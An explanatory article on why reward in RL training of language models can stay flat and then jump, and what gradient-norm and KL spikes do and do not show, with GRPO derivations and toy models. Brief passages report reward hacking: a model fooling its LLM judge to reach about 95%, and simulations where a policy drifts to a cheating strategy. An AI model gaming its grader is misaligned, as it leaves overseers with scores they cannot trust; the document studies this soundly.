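# Sudden reward jumps in reinforcement-learning training, and what spikes in gradient norm and KL divergence say about them

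## What a training run records, and the claim about spikes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempts, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and they use it most for mathematics, programming and work with software tools. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from those probabilities. When a program such as a unit test or an answer check decides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

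Reinforcement-learning runs are usually monitored through curves with one point per update. Reward often climbs gradually, but sometimes it stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to write programs for puzzles adapted from a Flash game about sorting robots. Before this training, the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After a warm-up stage that gave partial credit, the researchers switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose rapidly to nearly 100%. The flat stretch is called a plateau, and the rise is called a jump if it takes far fewer updates than the plateau.

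Now imagine two more curves beneath a reward curve of that shape. One is the gradient norm, roughly the strength of the push that each batch of attempts exerts on the weights. The other is a KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. Both lie low along the plateau, both spike as the reward takes off, and both settle afterwards. A common reading is that the spikes mark the moment when the policy reorganised itself around a solution it had just found. That reading contains four claims, and any of them can fail while the ones before it hold:

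1. The jump is real. The policy earns the reward far more often than it did, and the steepness does not come from the way someone scored or averaged the results.
2. Spikes accompany the jump. Gradient norm and KL rise there by more than they do at other times in the same run.
3. The spikes show a reorganised policy, as opposed to a harder push in a direction the policy was already taking, or an odd batch of data.
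4. The reorganisation is a solution to the intended task.

The last of these can fail even when the curves look perfect. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a run in which the score stayed flat for about 400 updates, then climbed to roughly 95% because the model had found a way to fool the language model that graded its answers.

### One update, step by step

An update starts with a batch of prompts. Sun and colleagues used 48 prompts and sampled 16 attempts, or rollouts, for each, so every update used 768 rollouts. The software that generates the rollouts also stores the probability it assigned to each token, the word or word fragment the model produces at each step. A grader then gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.

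The next job is to turn rewards into a direction of change for the weights. The oldest recipe for this is REINFORCE, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[(R(y)-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a rollout with tokens $y_t$, $R(y)$ for its reward and $b$ for a baseline, such as the average reward. The sum is the direction in weight space that makes this rollout more probable. The factor $R(y)-b$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than the baseline. The update makes the rollout's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value.

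Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If 2 rollouts in a group of 8 succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. (Dividing by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives 1.62 and −0.54 instead.) If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, so GRPO gives a rare success more weight than a common one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training runs that went wrong,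 treats this as a bias because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies groups that are almost unanimous. Dr. GRPO, a variant, drops the division, which would leave advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the first example.

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no reward gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a prompt with no correct rollouts also contributes nothing under REINFORCE or its close relatives when the baseline equals the reward that every rollout received.

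GRPO trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, and after the first of these the policy is no longer quite the one that produced them. The algorithm therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio between its probability now and its probability when sampled:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

The quantity that training maximises, which von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, sets out in full, is the average over tokens and rollouts of

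$$\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)$$

Ratio clipping, with the usual $\epsilon=0.2$, stops a token from a successful rollout from adding to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% since sampling. The fraction of tokens affected, called the clip fraction, is usually plotted as a separate curve.

The result is a gradient $g$, a list with one number for every trainable weight, or about four billion numbers for Qwen3-4B. The gradient norm is its length, $\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$. Most trainers then apply a second, unrelated kind of clipping. If the norm exceeds a threshold, commonly 1.0, they shrink the whole gradient until its norm equals the threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, a gradient of norm 4 keeps its direction but shrinks to a quarter of its length. Finally, the optimiser, usually a version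 of Adam, rescales each number by a running estimate of its recent size, multiplies by the learning rate and changes the weights.

The order matters for reading the curve because the logged norm is usually the one from before clipping. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a pretraining run, but the norm is recorded the same way in reinforcement learning. Its trainers clipped gradients to a norm of 1.0 and skipped five optimiser steps whenever the norm passed 5. This happened twice, at norms of 5.78 and 6.88, so the weights did not change at the two tallest spikes on the chart.

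A *trainer state* file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows something similar at the start of a GRPO run. The entry for step 1 gives a mean reward of 0.26, a gradient norm of 0.33, a KL of 0.0 and a learning rate of 0.0. The gradient was ordinary, but it changed nothing because the learning rate was zero. Gradient norm measures how strongly a batch pushes on the policy, and how far the policy then moves depends on how the optimizer uses that gradient, including the learning rate.

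### Entropy and pass@k

Two more quantities help to interpret a flat reward curve. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. If the policy gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token of its vocabulary as the next one, the entropy at that point is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

and trainers usually log the average over all tokens in the batch. A policy that is certain of its next token has an entropy of zero there; one that is torn evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds a useful warning: low entropy means that a model finds its own continuations predictable, which is different from their being right.

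Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A policy that solves a task once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@128 of about 12%. With a pass/fail reward, the reward curve is in effect a noisy plot of pass@1 averaged over the prompts. It looks equally flat whether the policy solves the task once in a thousand attempts or once in a million, although the second policy needs, on average, a thousand times as many attempts to get its first success.

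### Three quantities called KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as $P$ puts weight where $Q$ has little. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the value. Any two policies can serve as $P$ and $Q$, and training software uses at least three different pairs, often under the same label.

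KL to the reference compares the current policy with a fixed starting model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Trainers classically subtract $\beta$ times this KL divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting away from its starting model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, calls the expression the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls the same formula, written for a single token, the forward KL. Lambert also shows a run with $\beta=0$, and therefore no penalty, in which reward climbs while this KL rises and then fluctuates, and describes that pattern as healthy.

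The reference does not always stay fixed, either. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model in successive stages and measuring each stage's KL from the checkpoint before it. The KL at the end of a stage fell from 0.310 in the first to 0.055 in the fifth. The model's scores as an agent collapsed over the later stages, and KL measured from the original base model might have followed a different trend.

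Per-update KL compares the policy just before an update with the policy just after it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}})$$

Some code puts the two policies in the opposite order. Trainers use the KL divergence between successive policies to check that no single update changes the policy too much. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for instance, plots it next to the clip fraction and takes the smooth rise of both as a sign of controlled updates.

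The trainer-sampler KL involves no learning at all. Large runs generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Given identical weights, the two still produce slightly different probabilities, because they round and order their arithmetic differently. Li and Liu write $\mu$ for the policy that generates the data and $\pi$ for the one that training tries to improve, and the quantity is then

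$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

with the same $\theta$ on both sides. Ideally it is zero throughout, and engineers watch it as an alarm for numerical faults. The faults can do real damage. *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* traces a training failure to 16-bit rounding, which made tokens look as though their probabilities had moved when they had not, so that ratio clipping silenced them for no reason.

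These quantities are easy to mix up in practice. An earlier part of the monitoring series, by von Csefalvay (2025), includes a script that checks for four metric names and puts any it finds into one history with one warning threshold. Two of the four come from TRL, a widely used training library, where "objective/kl" is the distance from the reference and "policy/approxkl_avg" is the distance between consecutive policies. The same post notes that TRL's GRPO trainer logs "kl" only when $\beta$ is above zero. Many recent recipes have dropped the KL penalty, including those Lambert names for the GLM-5 and Kimi models. A KL curve from such a run may well show something other than KL to the reference.

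Differences in units also cause confusion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 as the healthy range for KL to the reference, while Verma suggests acting at about 0.5. The *Guide* defines its KL over whole responses, but many trainers log an average per token. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, so whether a KL value is high depends on whether it is a total or a per-token average.

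A small calculation shows why a spike in one KL need not appear in another. Suppose a task has one strategy that works. The reference model uses it in 1% of rollouts, and training changes only how often the policy uses it. When one update raises that share from 30% to 40%, the per-update KL is about 0.022 nats and KL to the reference rises from 0.78 to 1.18. Much later, an update from 98% to 99% has a per-update KL of only 0.004, but KL to the reference has reached 4.5. So a lasting jump raises the per-update KL briefly, while KL to the reference stays higher for as long as the policy keeps the strategy. The trainer-sampler KL need not change. A rounding fault, however, can raise the trainer-sampler KL during a plateau, when the policy isn't changing. *Using Gradient Regularization to Train Qwen-4B* describes an overnight run that was found in the morning with a gradient norm of effectively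 zero, 90% of groups uniform, and a trainer-sampler difference clearly above zero.

Averages can also hide a spike. Engineers at Microsoft (2026), writing about long runs with tool use, warn that loss, reward and mean KL are aggregates and can look stable while rare but catastrophic behaviour becomes more common. The observation that KL spiked at the jump is therefore incomplete unless we know which KL was measured and what it was averaged over.

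### Who reads spikes as reorganisation

The full claim, which combines both spikes with reorganisation, is common among practitioners and has no identifiable originator. Parts of it appear in published work. Sun and colleagues write that at the jump their model "discovers the key strategy", which describes the solution and does not depend on spikes. Verma comes closest to the language of reorganisation, writing that a flat early curve on a large model of the type trained there is usually "reorganization before a breakout". In the run behind that remark, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose from 1.2% to 29.7% in 20 updates. Verma's evidence for reorganisation was an entropy curve that dipped and recovered, together with continued disagreement within groups, and did not include gradient norm or KL. The plateau itself is also doubtful, since accuracy had already reached 5.0% at update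 10, the only measurement in between.

Verma's advice on the two signals is close to the opposite of the claim. According to Verma, a sudden spike in KL to the reference often means reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better) or instability, and the rule for gradient norm is "Spikes precede blow-ups". The *Hitchhiker's Guide* is blunter about KL: "Sudden spike = problem." The causes it lists include an excessive learning rate, reward hacking, a policy stuck on one response template and a single unlucky batch, but not the discovery of a solution.

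Some papers interpret spikes more favorably. *EP-GRPO* (2026) attributes sharp gradient-norm spikes under its own method to continued learning rather than instability, and *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) reports early spikes that coincided with shifts in accuracy, response length and format.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) makes the most careful, and weakest, version of the claim. It compares two runs that trained the same kind of model on different sets of mathematics problems. In the successful run, KL to the reference grew from 0.013 to 0.084 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.6. In the failed run, KL reached only 0.003 and the gradient norm was near 0.1. The paper concludes that growing KL together with a non-negligible gradient norm shows that training "is actually moving the policy". Two runs are weak evidence for a diagnostic, but the logic is hard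 to fault, because a policy that stays where it started cannot have learned much. However, the paper reports overall growth in KL between the first and last 20 updates, not a spike, and a policy can move a long way without reorganising anything.

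## Why reward can stay flat and then rise sharply

A single update rule, applied unchanged throughout training, can produce both a long flat stretch in reward and the steep rise that follows, even though they look like two different processes. This is easiest to see in a policy with one prompt to answer and one parameter to adjust.

### One prompt and one number

Suppose the policy answers the prompt correctly with probability

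$$p=\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the only weight, and the logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. At $\theta=0$ the policy succeeds half the time, and at $\theta=-6.9$ it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward is simply $p$, and its gradient is $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$. Gradient ascent moves $\theta$ in proportion to that gradient. If $t$ counts updates multiplied by the learning rate, then $d\theta/dt=p(1-p)$, and the chain rule gives

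$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{dp}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=[p(1-p)]^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ enters twice. When $p$ is small, successes are rare, so the average update to $\theta$ is small. A given change in $\theta$ also hardly changes $p$, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. The success rate grows by about 0.000001 per unit of time at $p=0.001$ and by 0.0625 at $p=0.5$, which is more than 60,000 times as fast.

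Integrating gives the time between any two success rates:

$$t=\left[\,2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}\,\right]_{p_{\text{start}}}^{p_{\text{end}}}$$

Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.1% to 50% takes about 1,013 units of time, while raising it from 10% to 90% takes about 27. About 905 of the 1,013 units are spent going from 0.1% to 1%, a change that would be invisible on a chart running from 0 to 100%. Reward can therefore jump without any sudden event, and in this example the policy was already giving the right answer occasionally at the start.

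The length of the plateau depends mostly on the $1/p$ term, so a starting $p$ ten times lower makes the plateau about ten times longer. The climb still takes 27 units, so the jump looks sharper by comparison. The equation also predicts a slow finish, with 95 units needed to go from 90% to 99%.

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) attribute the slow start to the way a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own training data, because an incompetent policy produces little worth learning from. In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the correct answer every time, the push on $\theta$ is $1-p$ instead of $p(1-p)$. With that push, $p$ rises from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 8 units, less than the 13 it needs to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

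### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

For pass/fail rewards and a very large group, the standard deviation by which GRPO divides is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the push on $\theta$ becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=[p(1-p)]^{1.5}$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this equation in *Rate or Fate?* and solve it in closed form, though they use $p$ for the probability of failure. With $p$ as the success rate, the time between two success rates is the change in $2(2p-1)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 63 units, and the climb takes about 11. Changing the learning rate would scale both times equally, so their ratio would stay the same. The wait is 6 times as long as the climb here, compared with 38 times under the plain gradient.

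The difference comes from the extra weight that GRPO gives a rare success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage of a success as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is about 32 at $p=0.001$ and 1 at $p=0.5$. The length of the plateau therefore grows only with $1/\sqrt{p}$, so a starting success rate ten times lower makes it about three times longer. Two trainers with the same policy and task can produce jumps of different sharpness just because one of them divides the advantage by the reward's standard deviation.

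*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows the effect in a simulation of 6,000 such one-number policies, each trained for 150 updates. Their starting success rates were drawn from a language model's record on real mathematics problems. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached a mean success rate of 0.99, while Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, reached 0.88.

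A grader that wrongly passes some failures reduces this advantage. If it passes 1% of them, the standard deviation stays near 0.1 even when true successes are far rarer, so GRPO magnifies those successes less. In the noisy version of Rad and colleagues' equation, true success at $p=0.001$ grows about 3.3 times more slowly than with a perfect grader.

### Groups too small to contain a success

Both equations use the average over infinitely many rollouts. A real group has perhaps 8 or 16, and many such groups are uniform, with the same reward for every rollout and so no gradient. A group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability

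$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

For $G=16$, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is about 1.6% at $p=0.001$, 15% at $p=0.01$ and 81% at $p=0.1$. *Where Groups Split* (2026) considers a milder case, in which the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, and finds that in 66% of groups of 8, all responses get the same reward.

Such prompts are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. At a group size of 8, the formula gave 44% of groups as uniform, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Many of these groups were uniform because the model always succeeded, so the figure covers all wasted groups, including those with no failures. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) describes a programming run whose success rate had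 fallen to 2% by update 200, which leaves about 85% of groups of 8 without a gradient. The paper adds that doubling the group size only halves the success rate at which half the groups are uniform.

Uniform groups do more to GRPO than waste computation. Bay and Yearick give its exact average push for a finite group:

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

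When $p$ is far below $1/G$, nearly every mixed group contains exactly one success. Its standard deviation is then $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, or 0.24 for 16 rollouts, regardless of $p$, so the extra weight on rare successes stops growing as $p$ falls. The average push falls to about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, the success rate again grows in proportion to $p^2$, and the plateau lengthens with $1/p$. Numerically integrating the exact sum for $G=16$ shows that rising from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 270 units, compared with 63 for very large groups. The climb still takes about 11 units.

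Without the division, small groups hardly affect the average speed. Subtracting the group's own mean only reduces the average push to $(G-1)/G$ of its size, or 15/16 here, because the few mixed groups contribute enough to make up for the many uniform ones.

Under either rule, though, when the plateau ends depends on luck. With one prompt at $p=0.001$ and one group of 16 per update, the first mixed group arrives after 63 updates on average, but one run in ten gets it within 7 updates and one in ten takes more than 143. With GRPO and a learning rate of 1, that group raises the odds of success by about 27%, so an early success tends to bring the next one sooner. Larger batches only partly reduce this variation. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the 768 rollouts per update that Sun and colleagues used would contain no success in 46% of updates. At one in a million, the first success would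 take about 1,300 updates on average.

### When the policy never succeeds

Every growth equation above gives zero at $p=0$. Rad and colleagues call this an absorbing state, meaning that training can strengthen a correct strategy the policy already samples but cannot create one it never samples. A language model gives every possible output some probability, but in practice training cannot strengthen a strategy that is too rare to be sampled during the run. Verma observed a run in which reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 updates because every attempt in every group failed.

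Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried to get past this barrier on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Denser rewards, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment all failed, but adding easier examples to the training data worked without any change to the algorithm. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives theoretical support for the importance of easy examples. In the simplified transformers it studies, a policy trained without them stays essentially where it began, even after exponentially long training.

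Some algorithms do get a gradient from a group in which every attempt fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so every success scores +1 and every failure −1. In the one-number policy, a group of 16 failures then pushes $\theta$ upward by $p$. Learning depends much less on luck as a result, but it is still slow, because the push is only 0.001 at $p=0.001$ and zero at $p=0$. In a language model, when an update makes one wrong answer less likely, the freed probability goes to the other answers in proportion to what they already had, so most of it goes to other wrong answers.

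Experiments give mixed results on whether groups in which every answer fails help training. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. Their method learned less well when they removed these groups' contribution to the gradient. On school mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 1.3%, all-failing groups dominated the gradient, so Heckel et al. ignored them for the first 50 or 100 updates.

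### How the optimiser and the horizontal axis shape the curve

Plain gradient ascent on $\theta$ is itself an assumption, and the plateau turns out to depend on it a good deal. Heckel and colleagues analyse an idealised update that chooses the best new policy subject to a KL penalty for moving away from the previous one. Without GRPO's division, each such update shifts the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a fixed amount, however rare success is. One of the two factors of $p(1-p)$ disappears:

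$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)$$

(with the penalty strength set to 1). This is ordinary logistic growth. Getting from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 6.9 units and the climb takes 4.4, so the plateau shrinks to a gradual start. With GRPO's division, getting from 0.001 to 0.5 takes less time than the climb.

But the KL-penalised update assumes an unlimited supply of rollouts. Heckel and colleagues therefore also measure time in a way that accounts for the number of rollouts, multiplying by $1/p$ because the policy needs roughly that many attempts for one success. By this measure, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,005 units, and the plateau returns.

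| Update rule | Growth of $p$ per unit of time | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $[p(1-p)]^2$ | 1,013 | 26.6 | 38 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $[p(1-p)]^{1.5}$ | 63 | 10.7 | 6 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | $p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[g]$ | about 270 | 11.5 | 23 |
| Supervised learning | $p(1-p)^2$ | 7.9 | 13.3 | 0.6 |
| KL-penalised update, no division | $p(1-p)$ | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
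| KL-penalised update, GRPO division | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| KL-penalised update, no division, charged for rollouts | $p^2(1-p)$ | 1,005 | 13.3 | 76 |

Mroueh assumes that every iteration fully solves its optimisation problem, with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. If the reference policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the penalty has weight 1, Mroueh's formula gives a success rate of practically 100% after a single iteration. The flat period in the simpler equations therefore comes from small steps and scarce successes rather than from the reward itself.

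DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones. For the one-number policy, every update then moves $\theta$ by at least 0.24, so raising the success rate from 0.001 to 0.1 takes fewer than 20 units. The plateau almost vanishes when reward is plotted against updates, but it remains when reward is plotted against rollouts, because at first the trainer has to sample about 63 groups to keep one.

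Language-model trainers mostly use Adam or AdamW rather than the plain gradient or the idealised KL-penalised step, as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes. Adam rescales the gradient, so a small but steady gradient produces a nearly full-sized step, and growth should be closer to logistic. On a plateau, however, the gradient is mostly noise with an occasional success, which Adam cannot turn into steady progress. Adam also steps along a running average of past gradients, so the weights keep moving for a while even when a batch consists entirely of uniform groups. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient steps matched or beat AdamW on several RLVR tasks, which makes the plain-gradient rows of the table more relevant. But it compared final performance, which does not show how long a plateau should last under each optimiser.

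### Several ways to earn reward

With more than two possible answers, a policy can also get stuck on a mediocre one. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) study policies that choose among fixed actions. They prove that the gradient norm is at least the probability of the best action times the reward still to be gained, and show by example that this dependence on the best action's probability is unavoidable. When that probability is small, the gradient can be close to zero even if the policy is far from optimal.

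Their example has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. One policy starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% for these actions, and after 100 updates it is close to always choosing the best one. The other starts with 1%, 5% and 94%. It shifts to the action with reward 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Progress is slow because, once the policy gets 0.9 almost every time, the best action is only 0.1 better than average and the policy rarely chooses it. The reward therefore plateaus near its maximum. Both runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the plateau.

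The best action can even become less likely before it becomes more likely. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) attributes this to training against poor actions, which strengthens whichever action is already dominant. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs tasks with many successive states in which the best action's score keeps falling until the policy has learned other states. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with tokens. The expected change in a token's score is proportional to its probability, so training first strengthens good tokens that the policy already uses, and a better but rarer token gains only once those are close to saturation. Reward would then rise, level off, and rise again.

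If two strategies earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, but the policy samples the likelier one more often and so reinforces it more. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing. The effect is large when both probabilities start low. For example, if two strategies that always succeed start at 0.2% and 0.1%, and everything else fails, following the exact gradient raises their ratio from 2 to 1 to about 17 to 1 by the time total success reaches 50%, and to about 48 to 1 at 90%. Most of this change happens while reward is rising, but the starting probabilities already determine which strategy will dominate.

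That rule holds less strictly when sampling is finite. In simulations by the research group Geodesic, policies that began with two equally likely, equally good actions came to favour one or the other depending on what they sampled early. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the outcomes vary more. Geodesic also simulated an honest strategy that earns 0.8 on average and a cheating strategy that earns 1.0. If cheating started out rare enough, the policy learned the honest strategy first and drifted to cheating only with prolonged training. The group stresses that these toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way.

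### Tasks that get in each other's way

The equations so far treat a prompt as if it had the policy to itself. Schaul and colleagues looked at what happens when two tasks share a weight, in the smallest setting they could solve exactly. Each task has two possible actions and a different correct one, and the shared weight favours the same action in both. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the two success rates, and write $u_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $u_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. The first success rate changes as

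$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=u_1(2u_1-u_2)$$

Without the interference term $-u_2$, this would be the earlier growth equation with a factor of 2. At $J_1=0.05$ and $J_2=0.3$, $u_2$ is 0.21 and $2u_1$ is only 0.095, so the first task gets worse while the second improves. Once the policy has mastered the second task, the interference fades and the first task improves from a lower success rate than it began with, so the total reward climbs, flattens and climbs again.

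Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference and show that it requires both tasks that compete for shared weights and a policy that generates its own training data. The plateaus disappeared when they either gave each task its own network or chose actions uniformly at random instead of from the policy. With eight tasks, the curves went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last.

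A plateau can also arise in a policy with hundreds of weights and one task. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RL Perceptron*, analyse a simple network that makes a series of left-or-right decisions and is rewarded only if they all match those of a hidden teacher network. They reduce its 900 weights to two quantities, the length of the weight vector and its alignment with the teacher's, and their equations for these closely match simulated training. Reward stays flat and then jumps, and the plateau is longer when each attempt involves more decisions. The same network has no plateau under supervised learning.

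Penalising failure shortened the flat period, but a large penalty could leave the network stuck at poor performance. Rewarding attempts that got only some decisions right also sped up early learning, but lowered final accuracy. To keep the mathematics tractable, the analysis assumes that the network's decisions don't affect what it sees next. This assumption doesn't hold for a language model, where every token changes the context for the next one.

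### Where a language model departs from the equation

The logged reward is an average over many prompts. Under the plain gradient, a prompt that starts at a 0.2% success rate reaches 50% after about 511 units, and one that starts at 0.1% does so after about 1,013. Each climb from 10% to 90% lasts only 27 units, so the first prompt finishes its climb long before the second begins. If prompts learned independently, even modest differences in their starting success rates would turn many sharp jumps into a long, gradual rise in the average. A steep rise in the average therefore suggests that the prompts started at very similar success rates, or that progress on some of them helped the rest, as happens when they share a strategy. Theories of mixed difficulty, such as *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), describe how progress can pass from easier prompts to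 harder ones.

Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's gradient for one group is the group's standard deviation times a contrast, which is the average direction that makes its successes more likely minus the average direction that makes its failures more likely. The equation holds this contrast fixed, because it always equals 1 in the one-number policy. In a language model, the contrast is a vector over billions of weights, and its length and direction can change during training. A network could learn features during the plateau that later make successes easier to reinforce, and the equation would not capture this.

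Training steps also have a finite size. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) derives a step-size threshold that depends on response length and success rate. Learning converges if the step size is below this threshold, and performance collapses if it is above. A learning rate that works during the plateau may therefore be wrong once reward starts to rise. Ratio clipping, penalties for drifting from the reference model, and rollouts from a slightly outdated policy also affect the course of training, and Bay and Yearick deliberately leave all of these out.

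Because of these departures, the equation is a poor tool for predicting when a particular language model's reward will rise sharply, but it is useful as a baseline. It shows that reward can stay flat and then jump even if the policy only grows steadily more likely to give an answer it could already produce. The shape of the reward curve alone therefore cannot show that the policy discovered or reorganised anything.

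## Recorded plateaus and jumps in language-model training

The best-documented reward jump in a language model comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained a model on robot-sorting puzzles. The model produced almost no complete solutions for about 450 updates, and then its success rate rose to nearly 100%. The puzzles belong to DELTA, a benchmark of computer-generated programming problems that tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it could not carry out before, and whether the model can then use that procedure on different problems.

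### The puzzle run in DELTA

In the original game, *Manufactoria*, robots arrive carrying strips of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects each robot. Some machines remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot according to it, and others add a colour at the back. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with a small new programming language, which no model could have seen in pretraining, and generated 14 families of puzzles. The jump occurred on a family called HAS, with 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Each puzzle requires a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

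The starting model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. These 12,800 failures rule out an average success rate above about 1 in 4,300 with 95% confidence, but a lower, nonzero rate remains possible.

Two sample answers give some idea of what training changed. The task was to accept tapes containing blue, red, red, red. The starting model rightly proposed a finite-state machine, which remembers how much of the pattern it has matched so far. But its program broke the rules of the puzzle language, and it rejected the robot at the first colour that did not fit, so it would have missed a pattern in the middle of the tape. The trained policy wrote a valid program that returns to the correct point in the pattern after a mismatch and keeps searching.

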